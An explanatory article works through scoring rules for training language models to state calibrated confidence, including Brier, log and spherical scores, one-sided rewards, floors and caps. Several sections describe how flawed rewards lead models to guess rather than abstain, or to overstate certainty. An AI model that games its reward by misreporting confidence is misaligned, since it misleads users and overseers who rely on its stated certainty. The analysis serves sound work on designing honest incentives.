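# Can one-sided reward schemes elicit honest, calibrated confidence from AI models?

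## What does it mean to reward a model for honest confidence?

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly to make answers more correct or helpful. They can also ask a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and base the score on both the answer and that number. Whether the model gets the highest score by giving an honest number depends on the scoring formula.

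Statisticians worked out formulas for rewarding honest confidence in weather forecasters and other experts long before language models existed. They usually wrote these as penalties, so a confident forecast that proved wrong lost points. Many of the signals that train language models can't penalize, because the lowest possible reward is zero. Such a reward is one-sided, and economists call the same constraint limited liability. Whether honesty can still earn the most under this constraint depends largely on what the model receives when its answer is wrong.

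The adjustment happens in small steps. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes each step as the product of the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make an output more likely and a number for how good that output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Training programs usually subtract an average reward first. For example, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several sampled answers to the same question, in this case 16. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. After dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, each right answer has a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This works even if the model doesn't want anything, so saying that an answer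 "earns" or "pays" is shorthand for saying that the program makes such outputs more common.

### Stated confidence and calibration

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write a confidence after each answer, either as a number such as 61% or as a word such as "medium". They distinguished this written confidence from the probabilities that a language model assigns to strings of text. A claim can be phrased in many ways, and each phrasing may be improbable even if the claim is almost certainly true.

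A model's *belief*, p, is the probability that its answer is right, given what the model knows. Its *confidence*, c, is the probability that it states. The model is honest, in this narrow sense, when c = p. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain about the answer to an arithmetic problem, even though the answer is either right or wrong and so has a probability of 0 or 1.

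Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they check *calibration*, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are correct. Suppose a model gives ten answers and states 70% confidence in each. If seven are right, its confidence matches its accuracy, but if only four are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten answers are far too few to judge calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly seven right in only about 27% of such batches. Evaluators therefore use large samples, group answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

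Calibration alone doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that gets seven of ten questions right and states 70% every time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Another model that also gets seven right might state 100% on five questions, all of which it gets right, and 40% on the other five, of which it gets two right. It is also calibrated on this batch, but its confidence is much more useful, so a good reward should score it higher.

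### What a right-or-wrong reward pays for

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, write a reward scheme as a pair of functions. A model that states confidence c earns f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. With belief p, its expected reward is

p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c).

The most common reward scheme in training for mathematics and code sets f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0. The expected reward is then p, regardless of the stated confidence c. A model with a belief of 0.7 expects a reward of 0.7 whether it states 10%, 70% or 100%. The reward doesn't push the stated confidence towards the truth, so the number the model states comes from something else, such as its earlier training.

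The same scheme favours guessing. "I don't know" earns 0, like a wrong answer, while any guess with some chance of being right earns more than 0 on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it names a random date and no chance if it admits ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that guessing is the dominant strategy under right-or-wrong grading, and finds that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way.

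Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much such a grade can leave out. By OpenAI's figures, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A developer looking only at accuracy would pick o4-mini, which scored slightly higher but made nearly three times as many errors. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot establish that right-or-wrong rewards caused o4-mini's guessing.

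### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* makes the stated confidence matter by setting the reward from that number and the outcome. The most obvious rule rewards exaggeration. In *Scoring Rules*, a course text on forecasting, Zhang and Ding consider giving a forecaster a score equal to the probability the forecast gave to whatever happened. Someone who says 90% for snow gets 0.9 points if it snows and 0.1 if it does not. If a forecaster believes the chance of snow is 60%, reporting 60% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.60.

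A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the true belief earns the highest expected reward, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. The right-or-wrong reward is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report earns the same as any other. So a rule can be proper without giving the model any incentive to report its true belief.

The best-known strictly proper rule goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau when meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. For a single answer, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. To turn it into a reward, subtract it from 1:

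f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = 1 − c².

For a model with belief 0.7, three possible reports compare as follows.

- Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the expected reward is 0.75.
- Reporting 0.7 earns 0.91 if right and 0.51 if wrong. The expected reward is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.
- Reporting 1 earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, for an expected reward of 0.70.

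Honest reporting maximizes the expected reward at every belief. The expected reward equals 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², and only the last term depends on the stated confidence c. That term is zero exactly when c equals the model's belief p. The incentive is weak near the honest report, so a model with belief 0.7 that states 0.6 loses only 0.01 in expected reward.

The Brier score also distinguishes between the two calibrated models in the ten-answer example. The model that states 70% for every answer averages 0.21. The model that states 100% for some answers and 40% for the others averages 0.12. This lower score is better because the model separates the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, even though both models get the same number right.

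Another strictly proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln c if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. At belief 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of about −0.61, against −0.69 for a report of 0.5 and −1.39 for a report of 0.99. A report of 1 has an expected score of minus infinity, because a wrong answer would score ln 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a method for training stated confidence with a reward based on this rule. A one-sided signal cannot reproduce the unmodified log score, because the score has no lower bound and adding a constant cannot lift all its values above zero.

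All of these calculations hold the answer fixed, but a model in training also chooses the answer. Under 1 minus the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns the full reward of 1, more than the 0.79 for an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues therefore add a *best-effort condition*, which requires that an answer that is more likely to be correct always earn a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues satisfy it by adding the right-or-wrong reward to the negative Brier score. An honest report then earns p² on average, so an answer with a higher p always earns more.

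### Where rewards stop at zero

That combined reward falls as low as −1 when the model states a wrong answer with certainty, and the training program can handle negative numbers. Rewards become one-sided because of how people collect and process the signal.

The simplest source of one-sided rewards is a correctness check. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* describes rules that compare a final answer, written in a set format, with the known solution. For programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. Both checks give a pass or a fail, and a fail receives zero reward unless a developer adds another scoring rule.

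Developers also train models on accepted answers only. They sample many answers from the model, discard the bad ones and train the model to imitate the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* includes such a stage, called rejection sampling. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RAFT, a method that learns only from positively rewarded samples, matched or beat more elaborate methods. If the filter keeps right answers and drops wrong ones, it drops a wrong answer whether the model stated it with 99% or 10% confidence. Both wrong answers become less likely only because training makes the accepted answers more likely.

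In open-ended tasks such as medical advice, a second model often grades the answer against a checklist, or rubric, in which some items can carry negative weights. The standard formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights, then forces the result into the range from 0 to 1. For example, if a rubric has 10 positive points and a penalty of 8 for a dangerous recommendation, an answer that earns 3 points and makes that recommendation has a total of −5, or −0.5 after division, and the grader records 0. Any further fault leaves the grade at 0, including misplaced certainty if the rubric penalizes it.

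Finally, human experts will rarely sign a contract that can leave them owing money. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, define limited liability as the requirement that the expert never has to pay the employer. Without it, they note, the employer could often pay nothing on average and shift all the risk to the expert. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, apply the same requirement when an investor pays an analyst for a forecast, and also cap the payment.

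The expected-reward calculation leaves out people's aversion to risk. With a Brier payment on a scale of 100, an analyst who believes an event is 75% likely and says so receives 93.75 if it happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, for an average of 81.25. Saying 50% guarantees 75. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will take the 75, so the rule is proper only for someone who cares only about the average payment.

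### Three schemes that look alike

A reward that never goes below zero can be set up in three ways, which are easily confused. A *success-only reward* gives nothing when the answer is wrong. A scheme can instead give something whether the answer is right or wrong, in amounts that shrink towards zero but never go below it. The third option is a *floor*, which replaces every negative score in an existing rule with zero. The table applies all three to Brier-type rewards at belief 0.7 and includes, for comparison, the right-or-wrong reward and a rule that keeps its negative scores.

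| Scheme | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Report 0.5 | Report 0.7 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Success-only | 1 − (1 − c)² | 0 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Paid in both outcomes | 1 − (1 − c)² | 1 − c² | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Negative scores allowed | 0.5 − (1 − c)² | 0.5 − c² | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Negative scores cut to zero | 0.5 − (1 − c)², at least 0 | 0.5 − c², at least 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

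Under the success-only reward, the best report is 100%, even though it rewards right answers exactly as the honest scheme below it does. The next section proves that no success-only reward can make the honest number uniquely best.

Honest reporting earns the highest expected reward because the model can earn a reward whether its answer is right or wrong. A model that states 70% and turns out wrong still earns 0.51, while one that states 100% and turns out wrong earns 0. Overclaiming therefore lowers the expected reward even though no reward is negative. The constant 1 in the formula is an *offset*, an amount added to every score regardless of the report or outcome. Replacing it with 0.5 lowers every expected reward by 0.5 and leaves the ranking of the reports unchanged.

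A floor also removes negative numbers, so it can be mistaken for an offset, but it raises only the worst scores. The floor raises the score for a wrong answer stated at 100% from −0.5 to 0. This increases the expected reward for claiming certainty from 0.20 to 0.35, which is more than the 0.29 for honesty. A floor that applies to fewer scores does less harm. If 0.75 replaces 0.5 in the last row, a model with belief 0.7 again does best by reporting 0.7, though only by 0.54 to 0.525.

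## Can a reward that never goes below zero still favour honesty?

A reward that never goes below zero can still favour honesty, as long as a wrong answer earns something and earns less the more confidently the model stated it. However, ruling out negative rewards limits how strong the incentive can be, and under that limit a small dishonesty lowers the expected reward only slightly.

### Why paying only for right answers fails

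A success-only reward sets g(c) = 0, so a model with belief p that states confidence c expects

p · f(c).

The belief only multiplies f(c), so the c that makes f(c) largest is the best report whether the belief is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. If f rises with confidence, every model does best by stating 100%. A developer could choose an f that peaks elsewhere, such as f(c) = 1 − (c − 0.7)², but then every model does best by stating 70%, whatever it believes.

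No choice of f avoids the problem. Suppose honesty were uniquely best at beliefs 0.6 and 0.7. At belief 0.6, reporting 0.6 would have to beat reporting 0.7, so f(0.6) would have to be larger than f(0.7). But at belief 0.7, f(0.7) would have to be larger than f(0.6), which is a contradiction.

Giving every wrong answer the same positive reward doesn't help either. If each error earns 0.3, the expected reward is p · f(c) + 0.3(1 − p), and the added term is the same whatever confidence c the model reports. Success-only rewards fail because the reward for an error doesn't vary with c, and this is true whether that reward is zero or any other constant.

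When a model states 0.7 instead of 0.6, its reward rises by R if its answer is right and falls by W if it is wrong. To favour honesty, the scheme must make a model with belief 0.7 gain on average from the higher report, so 0.7R > 0.3W. A model with belief 0.6 must lose on average from it, so 0.6R < 0.4W. Together these inequalities put R between 3/7 and 2/3 of W, which is possible only if W is positive. A wrong answer must therefore earn more at the lower stated confidence. Under the Brier rule with payments from 0 to 1, R is 0.07 and W is 0.13.

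The same argument works for any two reports strictly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that under any strictly proper rule, the reward for a right answer rises with the stated probability and the reward for a wrong one falls.

As the two reports move closer together, the allowed range for R shrinks to a single value. Healy gives the resulting ratio for smooth rules in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on eliciting beliefs. At confidence c, a small increase in confidence that adds one unit to the reward for a right answer must take c/(1 − c) units from the reward for a wrong one. The loss equals the gain at 50% confidence, but must be nine times the gain at 90% and ninety-nine times at 99%. Every smooth, strictly proper rule has this ratio, and the rules differ only in how much the rewards change at each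 level of confidence.

### Choosing a report means choosing a line

The full set of honest schemes can be described with a graph that has the model's belief p, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the expected reward on the vertical axis. Each possible report c is a straight line from height g(c) at p = 0, where the answer is certainly wrong, to height f(c) at p = 1, where it is certainly right. The model picks the report whose line is highest at its belief.

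Healy explains this with ordinary bets. A person chooses between $100 if an event happens and $100 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event 60% likely values the first bet at $60 and the second at $40, but choosing the first shows only that they think the event is more than 50% likely. If there is also a third option, a certain $75, someone who cares only about the average payment will bet against the event if they think it less than 25% likely, take the certain money between 25% and 75%, and bet on the event above 75%. Each well-placed extra option divides the range of beliefs more finely. With one option for every possible belief, the choice reveals the exact probability. Papireddygari and Waggoner use the same idea to design employment contracts, since an expert's choice from a menu of contracts reveals a belief.

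Let G(p) be the height of the highest line at belief p. The highest of a set of straight lines always forms a *convex* curve, which may bend upwards or run straight but never bends downwards. If the scheme is proper, the line for report c is the highest one at belief c, so it touches the curve there. It cannot rise above the curve anywhere else, so it is a tangent. Reading off the height of this tangent at the right and left edges of the graph gives the two payments:

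f(c) = G(c) + (1 − c)G'(c)

g(c) = G(c) − cG'(c)

Here G'(c) is the slope of the curve at c. If the curve has a corner at c, G'(c) can be the slope of any line that touches the corner from below.

The converse also holds. If the rewards come from applying these two formulas to any convex curve G, no report has a higher expected reward than an honest one. When a model believes p but reports c, its expected reward is G(c) + (p − c)G'(c), the height at p of the tangent to G at c. A convex curve never passes below its tangents, so this is at most G(p), the expected reward for reporting p. If G has no straight stretches, every dishonest report has a lower expected reward than the honest one.

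The statistician Leonard Savage published this characterisation in 1971, after earlier work by John McCarthy. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version that also covers scores of minus infinity. *U-Calibration* (2023) contains a short proof for penalties. In that case the forecaster looks for the lowest line, so the curve bends the other way.

For the Brier rule, G(p) = 1 − p + p², with slope 2p − 1. At p = 0.7, the height is 0.79 and the slope is 0.4. The tangent there reaches 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 at p = 1 and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 at p = 0. These are the rewards for right and wrong answers given with 70% confidence.

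Under a success-only reward, every line starts at zero on the left edge, so the steepest line is highest at every belief. The curve G is then that single line, and every belief leads to the same report.

The rule that rewarded exaggeration in the snow forecast, f(c) = c and g(c) = 1 − c, fails differently. All its lines cross where belief and height are both 0.5. As Healy's drawing of this rule shows, the line for 0% is highest when belief is below 0.5 and the line for 100% is highest when belief is above 0.5, so their upper parts form a V.

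### Moving a rule above zero

Adding an offset k to every score changes the expected reward to

p(f(c) + k) + (1 − p)(g(c) + k) = p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c) + k.

Adding k to every score raises each report's expected score by k, so the best report stays the same. On the graph, the curve and all its tangents move up together. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also keeps the reports in the same order.

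A developer can make any proper rule with a lowest possible score L and a highest possible score U one-sided, and it will still favour honest reports. Subtracting L from every score and dividing by U − L puts all scores between 0 and 1 without changing which report the rule favours at any belief. Liu and Saona use this conversion to treat any finite range of payments as a range from 0 to 1.

The constants for right and wrong answers can even differ, because neither depends on the stated confidence. That is why Damani and colleagues could add the right-or-wrong reward to the negative Brier score without disturbing the incentive for an honest number. Their combined reward runs from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives

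f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)²/2 and g(c) = (1 − c²)/2.

Healy presents the same rule, starting from the curve G(p) = (1 + p²)/2. A wrong answer earns 0 if stated with certainty and 0.5 if stated at 0% confidence, while a right answer stated with certainty earns 1. The rule therefore favours honesty without the negative numbers in the original reward.

Adding a constant can't keep the log score from going below zero, because the score has no lowest value. An offset of 10 keeps it non-negative for errors stated at up to about 99.995% confidence, and any larger offset fails at some higher confidence. Papireddygari and Waggoner exclude scores of minus infinity because they would violate limited liability. In their survey of elicitation methods, *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out that experimenters who want to use the log score have to truncate it, and that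 it then stops being strictly proper.

A one-sided proper rule also limits the highest possible reward, even if nobody sets a cap. If a model has belief 0.5, any report c earns it half of f(c) plus half of g(c) on average, and an honest report earns at least as much, G(0.5). Since neither f(c) nor g(c) can be negative, neither can be larger than 2G(0.5). Under the Brier rule, for example, an honest 50% earns 0.75, so no reward could be above 1.5, and the highest is 1. If the bonus for confident right answers were unlimited, a model with belief 0.5 would earn more by claiming certainty, unless a penalty offset the bonus.

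### How much incentive fits between 0 and 1

The slope of the line for report c is the difference between its two ends, f(c) − g(c). If both payments lie between 0 and 1, that slope lies between −1 and 1. The curve G consists of points on these lines, so its slope can rise by at most 2 from one edge of the graph to the other:

G'(1) − G'(0) ≤ 2.

The *curvature* G''(p) is the rate at which the slope changes at p, so the total curvature between 0 and 1 is at most 2.

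Misreporting lowers the model's expected reward only if the curve bends between the model's belief and its report. The tangent at the report then lies below the curve at the belief, and the gap is the expected loss. For a small misreport, this loss is about half the curvature times the squared difference between report and belief. If the curve is straight between the two points, they have the same tangent, and the model loses nothing by reporting the wrong number.

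Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that without a limit on scores, a designer could make incentives as large as desired by multiplying every score by a large enough number. This costs money with human experts, but in model training it may have no effect, because programs that divide rewards by their standard deviation cancel the multiplication.

For any rule with payments from 0 to 1, the average curvature cannot exceed 2. The Brier rule has a curvature of 2 at every belief, so any other such rule must fall below 2 somewhere. Healy concludes that the Brier rule has the largest possible minimum curvature. Schlag and colleagues similarly prove that, for a fixed range of payments and under a mild smoothness condition, any other proper rule gives a weaker incentive for honesty than the Brier rule near some belief. The Brier rule is therefore a sensible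 default for a developer who doesn't know which beliefs will matter, though another rule may give a stronger incentive at the beliefs that do.

The *spherical score* is one alternative. It gives a reward of f(c) = c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) for a right answer and g(c) = (1 − c)/√(c² + (1 − c)²) for a wrong one, so its rewards already range from 0 to 1. Its total curvature is also 2, but the curvature is about 2.83 at a belief of 0.5 and falls to 1 at either end, so misreporting lowers the expected reward most when the model is least sure.

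A V-shaped curve has all its curvature at one belief. Liu and Saona give an example that pays 1 if the report is at least 50% and the event happens, or if the report is below 50% and it doesn't, and pays 0 otherwise. A model with belief 0.75 then expects 0.75 whether it reports 60%, 75% or 90%, so the rule elicits only whether the belief is above or below one half. It gives a strong incentive to report the correct side, and Li and colleagues find that V-shaped rules are the best way to reward a forecaster for doing research.

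The log score's total curvature over all beliefs is infinite. Its curvature at belief p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99.

Gneiting and Raftery, following the statistician Mark Schervish, connect curvature to the decisions people make with a forecast. If a user acts on an answer only when its probability is above a threshold t, a misreport harms them only when the belief and the report are on opposite sides of t. The scoring rule's curvature at t is the weight it gives to such users. The Brier rule weights every threshold equally.

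Suppose the users of a medical model act only on answers that are about 90% certain. A developer might want to move all the curvature there, but only part of it will fit. As stated confidence goes from 0% to 100%, the reward for a right answer can rise by at most 1 and the reward for a wrong answer can fall by at most 1, which together give the limit of 2 on total curvature. At 90% confidence, nine tenths of the change in reward has to come from the reward for wrong answers, so the wrong-answer limit is reached first, when the total curvature is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

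That is still enough to make a difference. Spread evenly between 80% and 100%, it gives a curvature of about 5.6, nearly three times that of the Brier rule. For reports of at least 80%, the payments are

f(c) = 1 − 2.78(1 − c)² and g(c) = 1 − 2.78(c² − 0.64),

and every lower report earns the same as a report of 80%. The table compares this rule with the others when a model overstates its belief by 10 percentage points. Each entry is the expected loss, on a scale where the largest reward is 1.

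| Rule | Belief 50%, report 60% | Belief 70%, report 80% | Belief 90%, report 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Brier plus right-or-wrong, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Spherical | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| V-shaped, corner at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature only from 80% to 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |

The last rule penalises false certainty almost three times as heavily as the Brier rule does, but it gives a model that is 50% confident no reason to report 50% rather than 80%.

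### What a misreport costs

Under the Brier rule, a misreport lowers the expected reward by the squared error, (c − p)², which on the graph is the gap between the curve and the report's tangent. A report that is off by 0.01 therefore loses only 0.01% of the largest possible reward, one that is off by 0.1 loses 1%, and one that is off by 0.3 loses 9%.

Under the Brier rule, the expected loss from misreporting depends only on the size of the gap between a model's report and its belief. This is useful for language models, which often state confidence in round numbers. If a model may report only multiples of 10%, it always does best by choosing the one nearest its belief. Healy notes that, among proper rules, only the Brier rule and its rescaled versions have this property on every evenly spaced scale. Under the log score, a model with a belief of 99.9% should report 90% on this scale, because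 reporting 100% risks an infinite loss.

Losses this small are hard to detect in a noisy reward. If a model's belief is 0.7, reporting 70% rather than 60% earns 0.07 more when the answer is right and 0.13 less when it is wrong. The average advantage of the honest report is 0.01, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. Even if a developer scores both reports on the same answers, the expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent answers. If the model reports 100% with the same belief, about 37 answers are enough. If its report is off by one percentage point, it takes about 34,000. A proper reward should therefore correct gross overconfidence much more easily than it can refine a report that is already roughly right.

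Experiments with people give mixed evidence on what weak incentives achieve. Schlag and colleagues describe one comparison in which Brier-type payments brought stated beliefs closer to the actual frequencies than simply asking did, and another that found the opposite. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which half of the participants said they would have reported different beliefs without incentives, often choosing an easier answer. They advise that simply asking can be enough when people are fresh, the question is straightforward and nobody has a reason to misreport, but they recommend payments for complex or tedious tasks, where careless answers are a bigger risk.

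Healy illustrates one reason even attentive people may not report honestly. On a 100-point scale, compared with reporting honestly, someone who believes an event is 5% likely but reports 25% earns 6 fewer points if it doesn't happen and 34 more if it does. That can look like good insurance, although it lowers their score by 4 points on average. Switching to another proper rule would not remove the imbalance, because all proper rules trade points between the two outcomes at the same rate.

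The more serious problem arises when another part of the reward favours particular confidence reports. Suppose a second grader rewards a confident tone by adding a bonus of b × c to the Brier reward. The model then does best by reporting p + b/2, up to a maximum of 100%. A bonus of 0.2 for complete confidence therefore shifts reports up by 10 percentage points, subject to that maximum. If the developer uses the rescaled combination with the right-or-wrong reward, which has half the curvature, the same bonus shifts reports by 20 points. The size of the shift depends on the strength of the honesty incentive relative to everything else in the reward, so a developer could reduce the shift by giving the confidence score more weight.

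Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* studies this problem for experts who care about the decision that follows from their forecast. In his example, a company deciding whether to develop a new product asks a division head to estimate demand, and the division head gains influence if the project goes ahead. Suppose that the Brier rule pays for the forecast and that approval is worth an extra 0.04 to the division head. If the company approves any project with a forecast of at least 60%, a division head who believes the chance is 45% will report 60%, because doing so lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.15², or 0.0225. Anyone whose belief is less than 20 percentage points below the threshold has the same incentive to exaggerate.

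If the company knows exactly what approval is worth to the division head, it can subtract that amount from the payment and make honesty optimal again. If it has only a rough idea, Boutilier shows that the curvature of the scoring rule, after accounting for the division head's own stake, limits both the gain from misreporting and the size of the misreport. The company can tighten these limits by making the rule strongly curved just around the forecasts at which its decision would change.

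## What happens to reports when losses are cut off or capped?

Unlike an offset, a floor can change which report is best. Replacing each negative score with zero makes claiming certainty the best choice for many uncertain models, including some whose honest reports would never have earned a negative score.

### A floor under the Brier score

The reward max(0, k − Brier score) replaces negative scores with zero. Before the cutoff, a right answer scores k − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores k − c², where c is the stated confidence. If k is at least 1, neither score can be negative, so the reward is the ordinary Brier reward plus a constant.

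If k is below 1, a wrong answer earns nothing once the stated confidence reaches √k. Raising confidence further slightly increases the reward for a right answer without reducing the reward for a wrong one. The best report in that region is therefore 100%, with an expected reward of pk. By the same reasoning, the best report at the bottom of the scale is 0%, with an expected reward of (1 − p)k.

An honest report has an expected reward of k − p(1 − p), provided the floor doesn't affect either of its scores. Its advantage over the two extreme reports is

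honest minus 100%: (1 − p)(k − p)

honest minus 0%: p(p − (1 − k)).

The first line is positive only if p is below k, and the second only if p is above 1 − k. So when k is between 0.5 and 1, honesty is best only for beliefs between 1 − k and k. A model does best by reporting 100% if its belief is above k, and 0% if its belief is below 1 − k.

With k = 0.75, the honest range runs from 0.25 to 0.75. A model with belief 0.74 should report 74%, while one with belief 0.76 should report 100%, and no belief makes 80% or 90% the best report. At belief 0.8, an honest report earns 0.59 on average and a report of 100% earns 0.60. The floor doesn't change the scores for an 80% report, which earns 0.71 if right and 0.11 if wrong, but it makes 100% the better report by raising the score for a wrong answer at 100% from −0.25 to 0.

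On the graph of expected reward against belief, the floor raises the left end of the line for a 100% report from −0.25 to 0 and leaves the right end at 0.75. The raised line crosses the old curve at p = 0.75 and stays above it until p = 1. The lines for other reports above 86.6% also start at 0 but end lower on the right, so a model should never choose those reports.

This hurts calibration. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and it always picks the report with the highest expected reward. It will then report 0% or 100% on half its answers, and those reports will be right only 87.5% of the time.

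Training might not find the best report, because it moves in small steps. When a model's belief is 80%, the expected reward falls slightly as the report rises from 80% to 86.6%, then starts to rise. A model that varies its reports only a little around 80% would be pushed back to 80%. But a report of 90% has an expected reward of 0.592, more than an honest report, and language models often state round numbers like 90%. Once a model's belief is above 86.6%, every increase in reported confidence raises the expected reward.

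If k is 0.5 or less, the honest report is not the uniquely best one for any belief. A developer might naturally choose k = 0.25, because a report of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25, and the model would then be rewarded only for beating a 50% guess. A right answer is rewarded only if the model reported more than 50%, and a wrong answer only if it reported less. A model with belief 0.51 therefore does best by reporting 100%, and one with belief 0.49 by reporting 0%. The developer would learn whether the model thought its answer was more likely right or wrong, but not how much more likely.

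A floor distorts reports even more under Damani and colleagues' scheme, which adds the negative Brier score to the right-or-wrong reward, because every wrong answer stated with confidence above 0% scores below zero. If a training program raises negative rewards to zero, the scheme becomes a success-only reward, and the best report is 100% at every belief. Even with a floor at −0.5, a model whose belief is above 50% would do better to claim certainty.

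### A floor under the log score

An offset can't make the log score one-sided, so a developer has to limit its penalties another way. One option is to set a minimum score of ln 0.01, about −4.61, which is the score for assigning a probability of 1% to what happened. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence then scores −4.61 instead of minus infinity.

A model that reports 100% scores 0 if it is right and ln 0.01 if it is wrong. Honesty beats this when

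p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) > (1 − p) · ln 0.01.

An honest report and a report of 100% have equal expected scores at a belief of about 0.973. Above that, the best report is 100%, and below about 0.027 it is 0%. The floor affects only wrong answers stated at more than 99%, but the incentive to exaggerate begins when the chance of error is about 2.7%. For any small floor, this threshold is about e (2.72) times the floor. With a floor at probability 0.001, for example, the best report is 100% for any belief above about 0.9973.

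The distortion covers a much smaller part of the scale than it did with the Brier rule, but it still matters for some uses. A model that is 97.4% sure has about a 1-in-38 chance of being wrong, and a model that is 99.99% sure has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Under this reward both should say 100%, so the stated number wouldn't help someone who needs to distinguish a rare error from a very rare one.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for news and forecast events, and they identify this flaw in one of their own scoring options. They mostly use the negative Brier score, which needs no floor. For comparison, they also use a log score with a floor at 0.001, which they show isn't proper. In their counterexample, a forecaster believes one outcome has a probability δ smaller than 0.001. Reporting zero instead of δ raises the average score by −(1 − δ) ln(1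 − δ), because the floor makes the score the same either way if that outcome happens. At δ = 0.0005, the gain is only about 0.0005. The counterexample is enough to disprove properness, but honesty fails over a wider range, whenever the chance of error is below about 0.0027.

The problem is larger for questions with many possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite in an election a 96% chance and twenty outsiders 0.2% each, or 4% in total. All of these probabilities are above the floor of 0.001, but reporting 100% for the favourite and 0% for the outsiders still has a better expected score (about −0.276) than the honest forecast (−0.288).

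### Limiting the report instead of the score

The floor distorts reports because losses stop growing at a certain level of confidence while gains keep growing. With k = 0.75, raising the reported confidence from 86.6% to 100% increases the reward for a right answer only from 0.732 to 0.75, but a wrong answer earns nothing in either case. The extra 0.018 is therefore enough to lead every model with a belief above 0.75 to report 100%.

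A developer can fix this by capping the gains at the same point as the losses. To do so, the developer limits the reported confidence to a range before calculating either reward, so that 100% counts as 86.6% and 0% counts as 13.4%. For beliefs inside this range, the rule is the Brier rule, so an honest report earns the highest expected reward. A model with a belief above the range does best when its report counts as 86.6%, because the expected Brier reward falls as the report moves further from the belief.

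The table compares the two methods for several values of k. No score is negative when the report is limited to the range in the last column.

| k | Wrong answers earn 0 from | Honesty best with a floor on the score | Honesty best with a limit on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 10% to 90% | 5.1% to 94.9% |
| 0.75 | 86.6% | 25% to 75% | 13.4% to 86.6% |
| 0.6 | 77.5% | 40% to 60% | 22.5% to 77.5% |
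| 0.5 | 70.7% | No range | 29.3% to 70.7% |
| 0.25 | 50% | No range | Only 50% |

In the last row, the limit allows only one report, which always earns zero. Limiting the report can't compensate for an offset that is too small to allow more than one.

A cap on the reward, with no floor, is much less harmful than a floor with no cap. Suppose a developer uses 1 minus the Brier score but never pays more than 0.91. A right answer then earns 0.91 at any confidence from 70% up, while a wrong answer earns less as confidence rises, so a model that is 90% sure does best by reporting 70%. The cap makes confident models understate their belief, but models with beliefs between 30% and 70% still do best by reporting honestly. A floor also misleads models whose scores it wouldn't change if they reported honestly.

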